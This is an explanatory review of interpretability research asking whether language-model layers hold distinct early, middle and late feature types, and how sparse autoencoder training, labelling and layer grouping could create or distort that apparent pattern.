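# Are the early, middle and late layers of language models home to different kinds of features, or does the method make it look so?

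## What is meant by early, middle and late features?

Language models process text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. Researchers who study how these models work internally often say that the early layers deal with individual words and word fragments, the middle layers with abstract ideas, and the late layers with the choice of the next word. Much of the recent evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into a large number of components, many of which a person can recognise and name. But a sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network whose settings researchers must choose, and a person or another language model must then name the components it finds. The training, the choice of settings and the naming could each create a pattern across layers or distort a real one.

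### Layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP part (a small conventional neural network), which works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

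The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Everything in the sum, including the embedding, stays there until a later layer cancels it.

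The same paper considers a transformer with no layers, where the embedding feeds straight into the unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". So there is no reason to expect the unembedding to undo the embedding, because the embedding encodes the current token and the unembedding is used to predict the next one. Some models nevertheless use a single matrix for both, which is called tying the embeddings. Google's Gemma 2 models tie them, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B does not. In a tied model without layers, the score for "Obama" after "Barack" would equal the score for "Barack" after "Obama" (leaving normalisation aside). English word order isn't symmetric in this way, so the layers of a tied model have to account for the asymmetry.

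### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define one with two equations:

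$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here *x* is the model's vector at one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list of numbers, *f(x)*, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder uses the few nonzero numbers to approximate *x*. The length of the list is the autoencoder's width. Each entry is a latent, which has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The more *x* points in the encoder direction, the more strongly the latent responds, and the more of the decoder direction it adds to the reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the entry and "feature" for the property that the model is thought to represent. Older papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget that the link between a latent and a property needs an argument.

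There are two ways to determine what a latent is about. One is to collect the texts that activate it, which *Llama Scope* (2024), a suite of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, calls the encoder view. The other is to examine how its decoder direction affects the model's output, for instance by applying the unembedding to that direction and reading off the tokens it promotes. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods the same way, into input-based and output-based. The two approaches can give quite different answers for the same latent.

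Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction while keeping the number of active latents low. The average number active on one token is L0. How an SAE achieves sparsity depends on the activation function σ:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero. It needs an added penalty on the total size of the activations, which has the side effect of shrinking all of them.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest values and zeroes the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it because it fixes L0 directly, with no penalty to tune.
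- JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold that it learns separately for each latent, and leaves larger values alone. The number of active latents can then vary from token to token.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The latents don't capture the remaining variance, which could be up to 35 percent, so any count of latents leaves it out.

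Two kinds of latent complicate the counting. Dead latents are those that never activate, in practice not once in 10 million tokens. They made up roughly 2, 35 and 65 percent of the three Claude dictionaries, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent when they took no steps to prevent them. Dense latents are active on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10 percent, although the method is meant to find sparse ones. Researchers have sorted dense latents into several kinds, but one that responds to every third token is hard to classify as "token-level" or "abstract", and the count of each feature type can change depending on whether dense latents are included.

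Researchers usually train one SAE per layer. The residual stream contains a different sum at each depth, so the directions worth finding may differ too. Pooling the layers is also difficult in practice because activation sizes can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a raw squared error would mostly reflect the layers with the largest vectors. Lieberum and colleagues rescale the activations before training so that settings carry over from one layer to the next. Their suite of more than 400 autoencoders covers every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Training it took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, which helps explain why most earlier work on modern models stuck to a single layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) does the same for the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds sparse models that span several layers.

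Training a separate dictionary for each layer makes it harder to compare features across layers. Latent 500 at layer 5 is unrelated to latent 500 at layer 6, and a property that persists through both layers may appear as one latent in the first dictionary and three in the second. A plot of feature types against layer number therefore compares dozens of different dictionaries, each trained on the layer it describes.

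### Where the claim came from

The three-part division is older than its use for SAEs. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the activation function in their models' MLP layers to make individual neurons easier to interpret, then looked through neurons in models of 16 to 64 layers. One early-layer neuron they found fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending", a word that reaches the model in two pieces. A middle-layer neuron fires on numbers, but only when the number counts people. A neuron in the last layer fires on "st" and raises the score of "rag", as part of spelling out "stragglers". They described the early layers as "de-tokenizing", or assembling fragments into meaningful units, and the late layers as "re-tokenizing".

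The layer pattern came from open-ended browsing that the researchers said they had not tried to make rigorous, and they called it "very preliminary". The paper also includes a blinded experiment, in which evaluators judged neurons without knowing which model they came from, but it measured how many neurons were interpretable. The researchers had been unable to find most of the neurons behind the layer pattern in ordinary models. They also had in mind vision networks, which were already known to show a similar progression with depth. They later added the caveat that looking at a neuron's strongest activations reveals little about what it does when it fires weakly. On this evidence, the division was a sensible hypothesis, but nobody had yet measured it.

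*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early SAE paper, could not test whether features differ by depth because it studied a model with a single layer. In the same month, *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) applied sparse coding, a related technique, to every layer of four small BERT models. The embedding layer was the sparsest, and sparsity fell with depth before rising again in the last layers. The paper calls this consistent with the intuition that higher-level features accumulate and then only what is needed for the prediction remains. That may be right, but sparsity doesn't show what any feature means, and BERT predicts masked words rather than the next word.

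By 2024, researchers were using the division to choose which layers to study. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they thought it was likely to contain "interesting, abstract features". Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through their GPT-4 models because they wanted one rich in features "without being specialized for next-token predictions". Both choices are reasonable, but finding abstract features in the middle layer does not show that other layers lack them when no other layer was examined. Lad and colleagues, meanwhile, gave "detokenization" a more formal role as the first step in a four-stage hypothesis. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trace the borrowed term back to the 2022 paper in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*.

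### Three claims in one phrase

Somebody who says that a model has early, middle and late features may be claiming any of the following:

1. Feature types vary with depth.
2. They vary in discrete stages, so that adjacent layers within a stage resemble each other and differ sharply from the layers outside it.
3. The variation reflects computation that the model learned during training.

Evidence for the first claim doesn't settle the other two, though it is often presented as if it did. If the share of token-level features falls by the same amount at every layer, types vary with depth but there are no stages. Types can also vary with depth when the model has learned nothing. In a transformer with random weights, the first layers still receive the embedding of the current token, and each later layer adds more material to it, so token identity should be easiest to find near the input.

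Sharp changes between layers need not be learned either. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how latents take part in the next layer's attention, and in Gemma 2 they found an oscillation with a period of two layers. Gemma 2's designers built its layers to alternate between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the full text. Llama 3.1 has no such alternation and doesn't show the oscillation. A model could also learn to refine its representations a little at each layer, with no boundary between stages.

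### Four meanings of "artifact"

The suspicion that the division is an artifact of the method is just as ambiguous. It can mean at least four things, each of which would show up differently in the results.

The pattern could come from SAE training. An autoencoder reduces its error most by reconstructing whatever occurs most often, and *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the most common tokens each get their own latent, while rarer tokens share latents. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made latents harder to explain by token patterns, so if the SAE for layer 3 has a lower L0 than the SAE for layer 15, its latents could look more token-like even if both layers hold the same kinds of feature. Retraining the SAEs with a different width, L0, activation function or random seed would show whether the depth profile depends on these choices. A stricter test is to train the same SAEs on a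 randomly initialised model. If a similar profile appeared there, the language model's training could not have caused it, but either the architecture or the autoencoder could have.

Labelling could also make the layers look different. The "st" neuron is token-level if one describes the texts that activate it, and output-related if one describes what it promotes. Elhage and colleagues write that neurons of this type can be interpreted as decoding a word "when they occur in a layer late in the network". This is reasonable for a single neuron, but it uses the layer to decide the type, so a count of such labels by layer would be partly circular. One can test for this by relabelling the features with the layer number hidden, using both input-based and output-based descriptions. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares types of SAE with a procedure that would adapt well to comparing layers. Its labeller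 sees ten strong activations of a latent but not the type of SAE, the latent's number or the activation values. A latent passes as semantic only if one concept fits at least six of the ten and no surface rule, such as an exact word or a punctuation mark, is enough to explain it.

A third possibility is that averaging layers in groups makes a steady trend look like a series of stages. Suppose a model has 30 layers and the share of token-level features falls by exactly 3 percentage points per layer, from 90 percent at the first to 3 percent at the last. If the layers are grouped by tens, the averages are 76.5, 46.5 and 16.5 percent. A bar chart of these averages seems to show three separate stages, even though layers 10 and 11 differ by the same 3 points as any other neighbours. The grouping doesn't create the downward trend, only the apparent stages. Plotting every layer separately would show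 the steady decline. Moving the borders between groups is another test, because a boundary created by the grouping would move with them, while a real one would stay at the same layer.

The last meaning concerns the two fixed ends of a transformer. Tokens go in at the bottom and scores for tokens come out at the top, so any working model will have information about tokens near its input and information about predictions near its output. The measurement may be entirely correct, but the pattern would still reveal little about what the layers in between have learned. The input may also affect layers far above it. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that residual vectors stay very similar to the vectors of single tokens at all layers of the models it examines, with the token at the current position often among the closest matches.

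Early and late features are harder to tell apart in models with tied embeddings, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Liu and Deng counted latents whose directions line up with a coherent cluster of tokens, comparing encoder directions with the embedding (the input count) and decoder directions with the unembedding (the output count). In Gemma 2, which ties the two matrices, both counts are high early, lower in the middle and high again late. In Llama 3.1 8B, the input count starts high and dwindles within the first third of the model, while the output count starts near zero and rises to the end. A likely reason is that an early Gemma latent that only recognises "dog" also appears to promote "dog", because the same matrix is used to measure both. The two model families differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tying. A better test would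 train the same architecture with and without tied embeddings and compare the depth profiles. A simpler check is to leave out the layers nearest the ends and see whether any division remains among the rest.

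## How do feature types change with depth when they are counted?

Counting feature types layer by layer requires a rule that assigns each latent to a type and is practical to apply to a great many latents. Liu and Deng classified about two million latents, covering every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using only the weights of the models and their SAEs. Other researchers have run text through the model, intervened on its output, or had another language model write descriptions. The resulting depth profiles don't all agree, mostly because the studies define types differently.

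### Which tokens a latent reads and writes

Liu and Deng compute two lists for each latent, with one score per token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell_E = w_{enc}\,W_E^{\top} \quad \text{(input list)}$$

$$\ell_U = \mathrm{FinalNorm}(w_{dec})\,W_U \quad \text{(output list)}$$

Here *w_enc* and *w_dec* are the latent's encoder and decoder directions, *W_E* is the embedding, and *W_U* is the unembedding. FinalNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before the unembedding. A token scores high on the input list if its embedding points in the direction of *w_enc*, so the token's presence should activate the latent. A token scores high on the output list if the latent, when active, directly raises the model's score for that token.

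Any direction at all produces a top ten, so the test has to be whether those ten tokens belong together. From 23 candidate measures, Liu and Deng kept three that overlap only moderately:

- Levenshtein similarity compares spelling. For each pair among the top ten tokens, it takes the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divides by the length of the longer token and subtracts the result from one. The score is the average over all pairs.
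- Cosine similarity is the average similarity between the embeddings of the top ten tokens, so it measures whether the model itself treats them as related.
- Top-100 entropy converts the 100 highest scores into probabilities and measures how evenly they spread. It is low when one or two tokens take nearly everything.

A latent has to pass all three tests. Liu and Deng call the latents that pass "semantic", but "token-coherent" is a better name here because "semantic" is confusing for latents that are mostly token-level and output-related. The spelling test is fairly lenient. For example, one latent that passes, at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, has an output list that includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

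None of the three measures has a natural cutoff, so Liu and Deng picked a calibration layer in each model for each list and used its median on each measure as the threshold for all layers. The calibration layer for the output list is two thirds of the way up (layers 16, 27 and 20 in the three models), and the one for the input list is early (layers 3, 6 and 3). Half the latents at the calibration layer therefore pass each test. The share passing all three there can't exceed 50 percent, and it would be 12.5 percent if the tests were independent. Because the overall level of the count depends on the chosen threshold, only its rise and fall across layers is a finding.

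The thresholds also differ a lot between models. On the output list, the entropy cutoff corresponds to an even spread over fewer than two tokens for the two Gemma models and about 18 for Llama, so a 25 percent pass rate doesn't mean the same thing in Gemma as in Llama.

### A U in Gemma, two slopes in Llama

An average of 24.01 percent of latents per layer pass the output test in Gemma-2-2B, and 25.62 percent pass in Gemma-2-9B. The averages for the input test are almost the same, at 24.66 and 25.16 percent, and in these models both counts follow a U shape across the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two counts slope in opposite directions, and the output count reaches over 50 percent at the last layer. The two curves cross at layer 11 of 32, where fewer than 1 percent of latents pass either test.

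Gemma's tied embeddings can explain the difference. If an early latent that only recognises "dog" also appears to promote it, Gemma's output count includes early latents that recognise tokens as well as late latents that promote them. Llama has a separate unembedding, so the same early latent's output list would contain unrelated tokens.

This explanation requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to be similar, and they are in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and Deng measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between them, though it falls to about 0.55 in the early layers. Two random directions in a space with the same number of dimensions would have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

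The Gemma and Llama SAEs differ as well as the models, which makes it even harder to attribute the difference in results to tied embeddings. The Llama dictionaries have 32,768 latents per layer and the Gemma-2-9B ones have 16,384, and different teams trained them with different activation functions. The encoder and decoder directions are also much less alike in the Llama SAEs, which would make the input and output counts differ even in a model with tied embeddings. An easy test would be to compare Llama's decoder directions with its embedding instead of its unembedding. If tying explains the difference, the missing left arm of the U should appear.

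Better evidence comes from within Gemma. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 latents from every layer of the same two Gemma models and gave each latent two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most:

- The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are among those 20.
- For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience,", amplified the latent heavily, and measured how much more probable the best-placed of the 20 tokens became.

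In the first half of both models, input scores are high and output scores are near zero. In the last third the reverse is true, and in the short stretch between them both scores are low. So Gemma also has two opposite slopes when measured with real activations and real effects. That fits the idea that the two arms of its U contain different kinds of latent.

Both scores miss some of the latents they are meant to detect. A latent that fires only on "Barack" and promotes "Obama" would have an input score of zero, even though it is clearly token-level. Latents with clear triggers do seem to be common late in the network. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which uses a trained model to describe latents, reports that its descriptions of what activates a latent still score above 80 percent at 70 and 90 percent of the depth of Gemma-2-9B. In the early layers, a latent can strongly affect the output and still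 get an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified a layer-8 latent whose top tokens are all forms of "primary", the model began to repeat "school", as it might after the word "primary". The output score counts only tokens on the latent's own list, so it did not capture this effect.

### How robust is the count?

Liu and Deng repeated their count with the thresholds at other percentiles of the calibration layer, making all three tests looser or stricter together. The table gives the average share of latents that pass. The last column compares the ranking of layers by pass rate with their ranking at the 50th percentile. It gives the lowest rank correlation found with thresholds from the 25th to the 75th percentile, where 1 would mean an identical order.

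| Model | Count | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile | Lowest rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | output | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% | 0.971 |
| Gemma-2-9B | output | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | output | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% | 0.971 |
| Gemma-2-2B | input | 48.8% | 24.7% | 2.7% | 0.720 |
| Gemma-2-9B | input | 44.9% | 25.2% | 4.5% | 0.905 |
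| Llama-3.1-8B | input | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 0.785 |

The share of token-coherent latents in Gemma can be 10 percent or 50 percent, depending on the threshold. The shape of the output profile hardly changes with the threshold, while the input profile is less stable.

The entropy test may be part of the reason. The entropy of 100 scores can't exceed ln 100, or about 4.6052, which it reaches when all the scores are equal. For the input list, the two Gemma cutoffs lie within 0.0004 of that maximum, so the test is separating latents that each have nearly equal scores. In that range the shortfall from the maximum is about half the variance of the scores, and the variance grows with the square of the encoder direction's length. The formula for the input list doesn't rescale the encoder directions, so if their length changes from layer to layer, the input count will change even if the same tokens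 still score highest. The output list doesn't have this problem, because FinalNorm puts all decoder directions on the same scale.

To check whether the token lists are coherent, Liu and Deng showed the top five tokens of each sampled latent to another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, without revealing how the latent had been classified. They sampled 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing latents per layer, at eight layers for each model and list. Agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement). But the sample excluded latents that passed only one or two of the three tests, where disagreement is most likely. For Llama, the check covered layers 16 to 30 on the output list and 1 to 10 on the input list, so it did not include the layers where each count is close to zero.

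Because the judge only saw token lists, Liu and Deng tested whether token-coherent latents affect the model's predictions by removing them one at a time. For each latent, they took the text that activates it most, subtracted its contribution at the token where it peaks, and recorded how far the score of its top output token moved. In Gemma-2-9B, the median shift stays between 0.8 and 1.4 up to layer 25, then climbs to 7.1 at layer 40. Removing a comparison latent that was active at the same token but had failed all three tests moved the score by only 0.02 to 0.13. Across both models, the token-coherent latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs.

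The result's direction is believable, but its size is probably exaggerated. Liu and Deng tested each token-coherent latent at its peak activation, on the token it responds to most, while the comparison latent only had to be active there. They matched the two for the length of the decoder direction but not for activation strength, and a weakly active latent adds little to the residual stream whatever its type. The experiment also can't validate the input count, because removing a latent shows what it writes but not what activates it.

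### What fills the middle?

In this scheme, a middle latent is one that fails both token tests. It could represent an abstract idea, mix unrelated things, or affect the output only through later layers. Abstraction is one interpretation of the dip in the U, but the count alone gives no reason to prefer it.

Liu and Deng propose that latents in the middle layers take part in attention. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer, compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position available to it, and gathers information mainly from the best matches. Liu and Deng passed each latent's decoder direction through the next layer's query and key matrices and calculated how well every latent, as a query, matches every latent, as a key. In Gemma, the average match is negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle,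 which is the U turned upside down. In Llama, it is negative almost everywhere but furthest from zero in the middle.

However, this average may not matter. A head uses a function called softmax to convert the matches for one query into shares that add up to one, and adding the same amount to every match leaves the shares unchanged. Liu and Deng use this fact to explain why Llama's negative values are harmless. But the average over all keys is an amount that every match has in common, so neither its size nor its sign affects the shares in their simulated attention.

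Liu and Deng's other attention results are based on the shares and don't single out the middle layers. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys receive more than 95 percent of its attention. On average, 39.5 percent of latents qualify in Gemma-2-2B, 53.8 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8 percent in Llama, and every layer has some. This count shows the two-layer oscillation in Gemma, a good sign that the method detects something real about the architecture. When they removed query specialists, attention shifted most at the shallowest layers they sampled (layer 5 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 in Llama).

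The same latent can both recognise tokens and steer attention. In most layers of Gemma, token-coherent latents have weaker attention scores than other latents, but in the early layers of Llama they can have stronger ones.

Many middle latents may still be about single tokens, but in a form that these tests miss. Liu and Deng compare each direction with the original embeddings. By the middle of the network, earlier layers may have moved the information that the current word is "dog" into a different direction. A latent that reads this new direction would fail these tests even if it fired only on "dog".

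Feeding tokens to the model avoids this problem. For *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm ran GPT-2 small on single tokens, each preceded only by the marker that begins a text, and recorded which latents became active. At layer 8 of 12, 76 percent of the latents in a public SAE responded to at least one token on its own. Under the early-middle-late division, one would expect mostly abstract features well before this layer.

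Responding to a token is weak evidence that a latent represents only that token, since a latent for politics might respond to "senator" without any context. When Dooms and Wilhelm tried to predict which tokens activate each latent, the top token matched for 39 percent of the responding latents, and at least one token matched for 66 percent. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of latents reconstruct common single tokens. They also checked the first 21 latents at this layer by hand and classed nine as single tokens and four as collections of single tokens.

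Their results do change with depth. For each latent, they took the text that activates it most strongly and looked for the shortest ending that was enough to activate it. At layer 5 a few tokens are always enough, while at layer 10 some latents need more. At layer 8, a minority of latents respond to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents seem to have more interesting meanings. So context matters more with depth, but in GPT-2 the context-dependent latents appear alongside a large population of token-driven ones that is still present two thirds of the way up.

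A stricter definition gives a completely different figure for the same SAE. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted a latent as single-token if it met three conditions:

- one token and its variants fill at least 60 percent of its top 20 activating tokens;
- the second-strongest activation is at least 30 percent below the strongest;
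- the token is a complete word.

Under the strict rule, only 364 of GPT-2's 294,912 latents count as token-level. Layer 0 has 331 of them, and layer 8 has one. The share of token-level latents at layer 8 is therefore 76 percent or 0.004 percent, depending on the definition. Both figures are probably misleading as estimates of how token-level the layer is. The strict rule excludes a latent that fires equally on "Park" and "park", and its complete-word condition alone reduces the total from 4,227 to 364.

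For Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues report a much flatter profile, with 82 single-token latents in layer 0, 157 in layer 2 and 110 in layer 11. They call this pattern distributed and conclude that the concentration in layer 0 is specific to GPT-2. However, they used a different rule for Gemma. They compared each decoder direction with the token embeddings and measured the gap between the best and second-best matches. They kept a latent if its gap was in the top 1 percent for its layer and its best match also passed an absolute threshold. With 16,384 latents per layer, this rule can select at most about 164 in each. The counts for layers 1 to 3 are 156, 157 and 149, just below that ceiling, so the method could not have detected it if these layers contained ten times as many single-token latents as layer 11.

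### Types defined by activating text

Some researchers have sorted latents by the text that activates them, as summarised by a language model or measured directly. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini describe 1,000 latents per layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B in a small formal language. This language has terms for an exact string, for a word in all its inflected forms and for a category such as colours. The terms can be chained, combined as alternatives or restricted to a topic. The form of the description then indicates the latent's type, so nobody has to decide whether the latent is "abstract".

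The descriptions get longer from early to late layers, and fewer of them consist of a single term. Inflected words become less common, while categories become more common. The trend appears in both models, and in Gemma it appears with dictionaries of both 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

This is good evidence that feature types vary with depth. It gives less support to a three-part division, because the trend runs in one direction, with no return to token-level features in the last layers. Such a return would be hard to detect this way, since the descriptions cover what activates a latent and not what it promotes. Description length is also an imperfect measure of complexity. Boggust and colleagues note that the descriptions of latents that mix several concepts are often long, incoherent strings of alternatives. If SAEs separate concepts less cleanly in deeper layers, descriptions would get longer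 there even if the concepts were no more complex. GPT-4o-mini also gave the same latent an identical description only 33.6 percent of the time when it saw different examples, although random inconsistency would weaken a trend across layers rather than create one.

Language offers a more objective way to define a type. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counts language-specific latents in Llama 3.2 1B and finds most of them in the middle and late layers. The paper connects this with the view that early layers turn words into language-independent meanings, middle layers process these meanings and late layers translate them back. The late-layer result fits this view, especially as deeper latents increasingly promote tokens of a specific language. The early and middle results fit less well, because we would expect many language-specific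 latents in early layers that convert words from each language, and few in language-independent middle layers.

The choice of text can also change a count. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures how much of a latent's total activation comes from its top 30 tokens. Even among the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features, between 30 and 78 percent of latents get more than half their activation from 30 tokens, depending on the model, layer and text. For the same model and layer, the measure was generally lower on one of the two text collections than on the other. Comparing token dependence across layers therefore requires the same texts at every layer, and even then the result may only hold for texts of that kind.

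Feature types should also be assigned without knowledge of the layer, as *ScopeSAE* (2026) does on a small scale. GPT-4o sorted 100 features into four types by their activation patterns, and a separate gradient-based calculation determined which layers each feature was selected from. Features for word families come mostly from the shallow layers, as expected from the usual division, but 34.8 percent come from the deep ones. However, the shallow group begins at layer 3, so the count leaves out the first layers, where Cho and colleagues found nearly all of GPT-2's single-token latents.

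## Is the change gradual, or does it come in steps?

In most counts, feature types change with depth, but stages would also require sharp borders between neighbouring layers. Averages over groups of layers can't show whether a model has such borders, since a steady trend and real stages can produce the same averages.

### How a slope can look like a staircase

Imagine a 12-layer model in which the share of token-level features falls in a straight line, from 0.9 at the first layer to 0.1 at the last. A second model has three real stages, and the share stays level within each of them:

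| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Steps | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The averages over thirds are 0.79, 0.50 and 0.21 for both models, so a bar chart of the thirds would look the same. The models differ only when neighbouring layers are compared. From layer 3 to layer 4, the share falls by 0.07 in the first model and by 0.29 in the second. A sample of 100 labelled latents per layer would be enough to reliably detect the drop of 0.29 but not the drop of 0.07, because the sampling error on the difference between two layers would be about 0.07.

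Naming each layer after its most common type of feature can make a gradual change look like a step, even when every layer is plotted. In the sloping model, the share of token-level features is 0.54 at layer 5 and 0.46 at layer 6. Layers 0 to 5 would be named "token-level" and layers 6 to 11 something else, which suggests a sharp border, although the share changes by about 0.07 there, as it does between all other neighboring layers. If output-related features overtook abstract ones near the top, the names would change again and the model would seem to have three stages.

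Averaging can also hide real steps. Suppose the model handles each token in a token-level way up to some layer and then switches abruptly, at layer 2 for some tokens and layer 9 for others. If the switching layers are spread evenly over the depth of the model, the average over all tokens falls in a straight line. A smooth profile therefore rules out an abrupt switch at the same layer for all tokens, but not abrupt switches at different layers for individual tokens.

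### What a border would look like

The share of each feature type also depends heavily on how researchers define the types. Comparing the latents of adjacent layers avoids this problem. For each latent in one layer, a researcher can find the latent in the next layer with the most similar decoder direction, then measure what fraction of latents have no close match. If the model changes gradually, that fraction should be about the same at every transition. If the model has stages, the fraction should be low within each stage and jump at the borders, so three stages would produce two jumps.

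Another test is to follow one layer's latents upward through several layers. If the change is gradual, similarity should fade with distance from any starting layer. If it comes in stages, similarity should drop sharply at the same layer, whichever layer of the stage one starts from.

Because one SAE may split a property that another represents with a single latent, Cho and colleagues also compared whole subspaces. For each layer, they took the 50 directions that account for most of the variation among the decoder directions, and they measured how well the spaces spanned by these directions line up in adjacent layers:

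$$\text{alignment}(\ell, \ell+1) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\cos\theta_i$$

The angles θ are called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the fiftieth. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

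Unrelated subspaces still score above 0, however, because two 50-dimensional subspaces overlap at least slightly by chance unless the full space has many more dimensions. For random subspaces, the average squared cosine is 50 divided by the number of dimensions in the full space. This gives an alignment of about 0.22 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and about 0.13 in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304.

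The top of the scale needs a baseline too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs differ even when researchers retrain them on the same data, so adjacent layers will never match perfectly. Suppose that 70 percent of latents match between two SAEs trained on layer 8, and that 65 percent of the latents at layer 8 have a match at layer 9. The 65 percent figure alone makes it seem that about a third of the features change between the layers, but compared with the 70 percent baseline, hardly any seem to change. The best comparison for two adjacent layers is therefore a pair of SAEs trained on the same layer with different random seeds.

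### A sharp break near the input

Cho and colleagues found the lowest alignment at the first transition in both models. The table below gives their values next to L0 values for the Gemma SAEs. The L0 values come from *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), which lists them for the standard SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts SAEs and descriptions of their latents. Cho and colleagues also took their SAEs from Neuronpedia, so they probably used the same ones.

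| Transition | Alignment, GPT-2 small | Alignment, Gemma-2-2B | L0 of the two Gemma SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 102, 108 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 108, 141 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 141, 59 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 59, 125 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 125, 68 |
| Average from layer 5 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 68 to 83, then 116 at the last layer |

GPT-2 shows a clear step. The value for its first transition is barely above chance, and every later value is above 0.9. Gemma's change looks more gradual, with values that start at 0.23, where chance would give 0.13, and rise unevenly to about 0.5.

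The uneven L0 of the early Gemma SAEs doesn't seem to explain how well they align. The two SAEs at the first transition have almost the same L0, and the biggest change in L0, from 141 to 59, occurs where alignment is best among the early layers.

Layer numbers are a bigger problem for the comparison, since "layer 0" refers to different places in the two models. The public GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream before each layer, as Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, so the one numbered 0 reads the embedding. The Gemma SAEs read the residual stream after each layer. The first transition in the table is therefore the change made by GPT-2's first layer, but by Gemma's second.

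GPT-2's architecture makes its cliff much less surprising. Before the first layer, the vector depends only on the current token and its position, so latents there can only be about one or both of these. Context can first enter in the first layer, so the change from "token only" to "token plus context" has to happen there, though training determines how large it is. This also helps explain why nearly all of GPT-2's single-token latents are in layer 0.

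This explanation can't apply to Gemma's first transition, because Gemma's layer 0 SAE already reads the output of a complete layer. A large change here is more likely to reflect something the model learned. But it doesn't look like the border between token-level and abstract features, because there are strongly token-related features on both sides, and the number of single-token latents nearly doubles across the transition.

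GPT-2 also shows no sign of the second border that the early-middle-late division would require. The evidence from Gemma is weaker because 0.51 is an average over about 20 transitions. A single transition could fall to 0.1 and lower the average by only 0.02.

### Two measures that disagree about the rest

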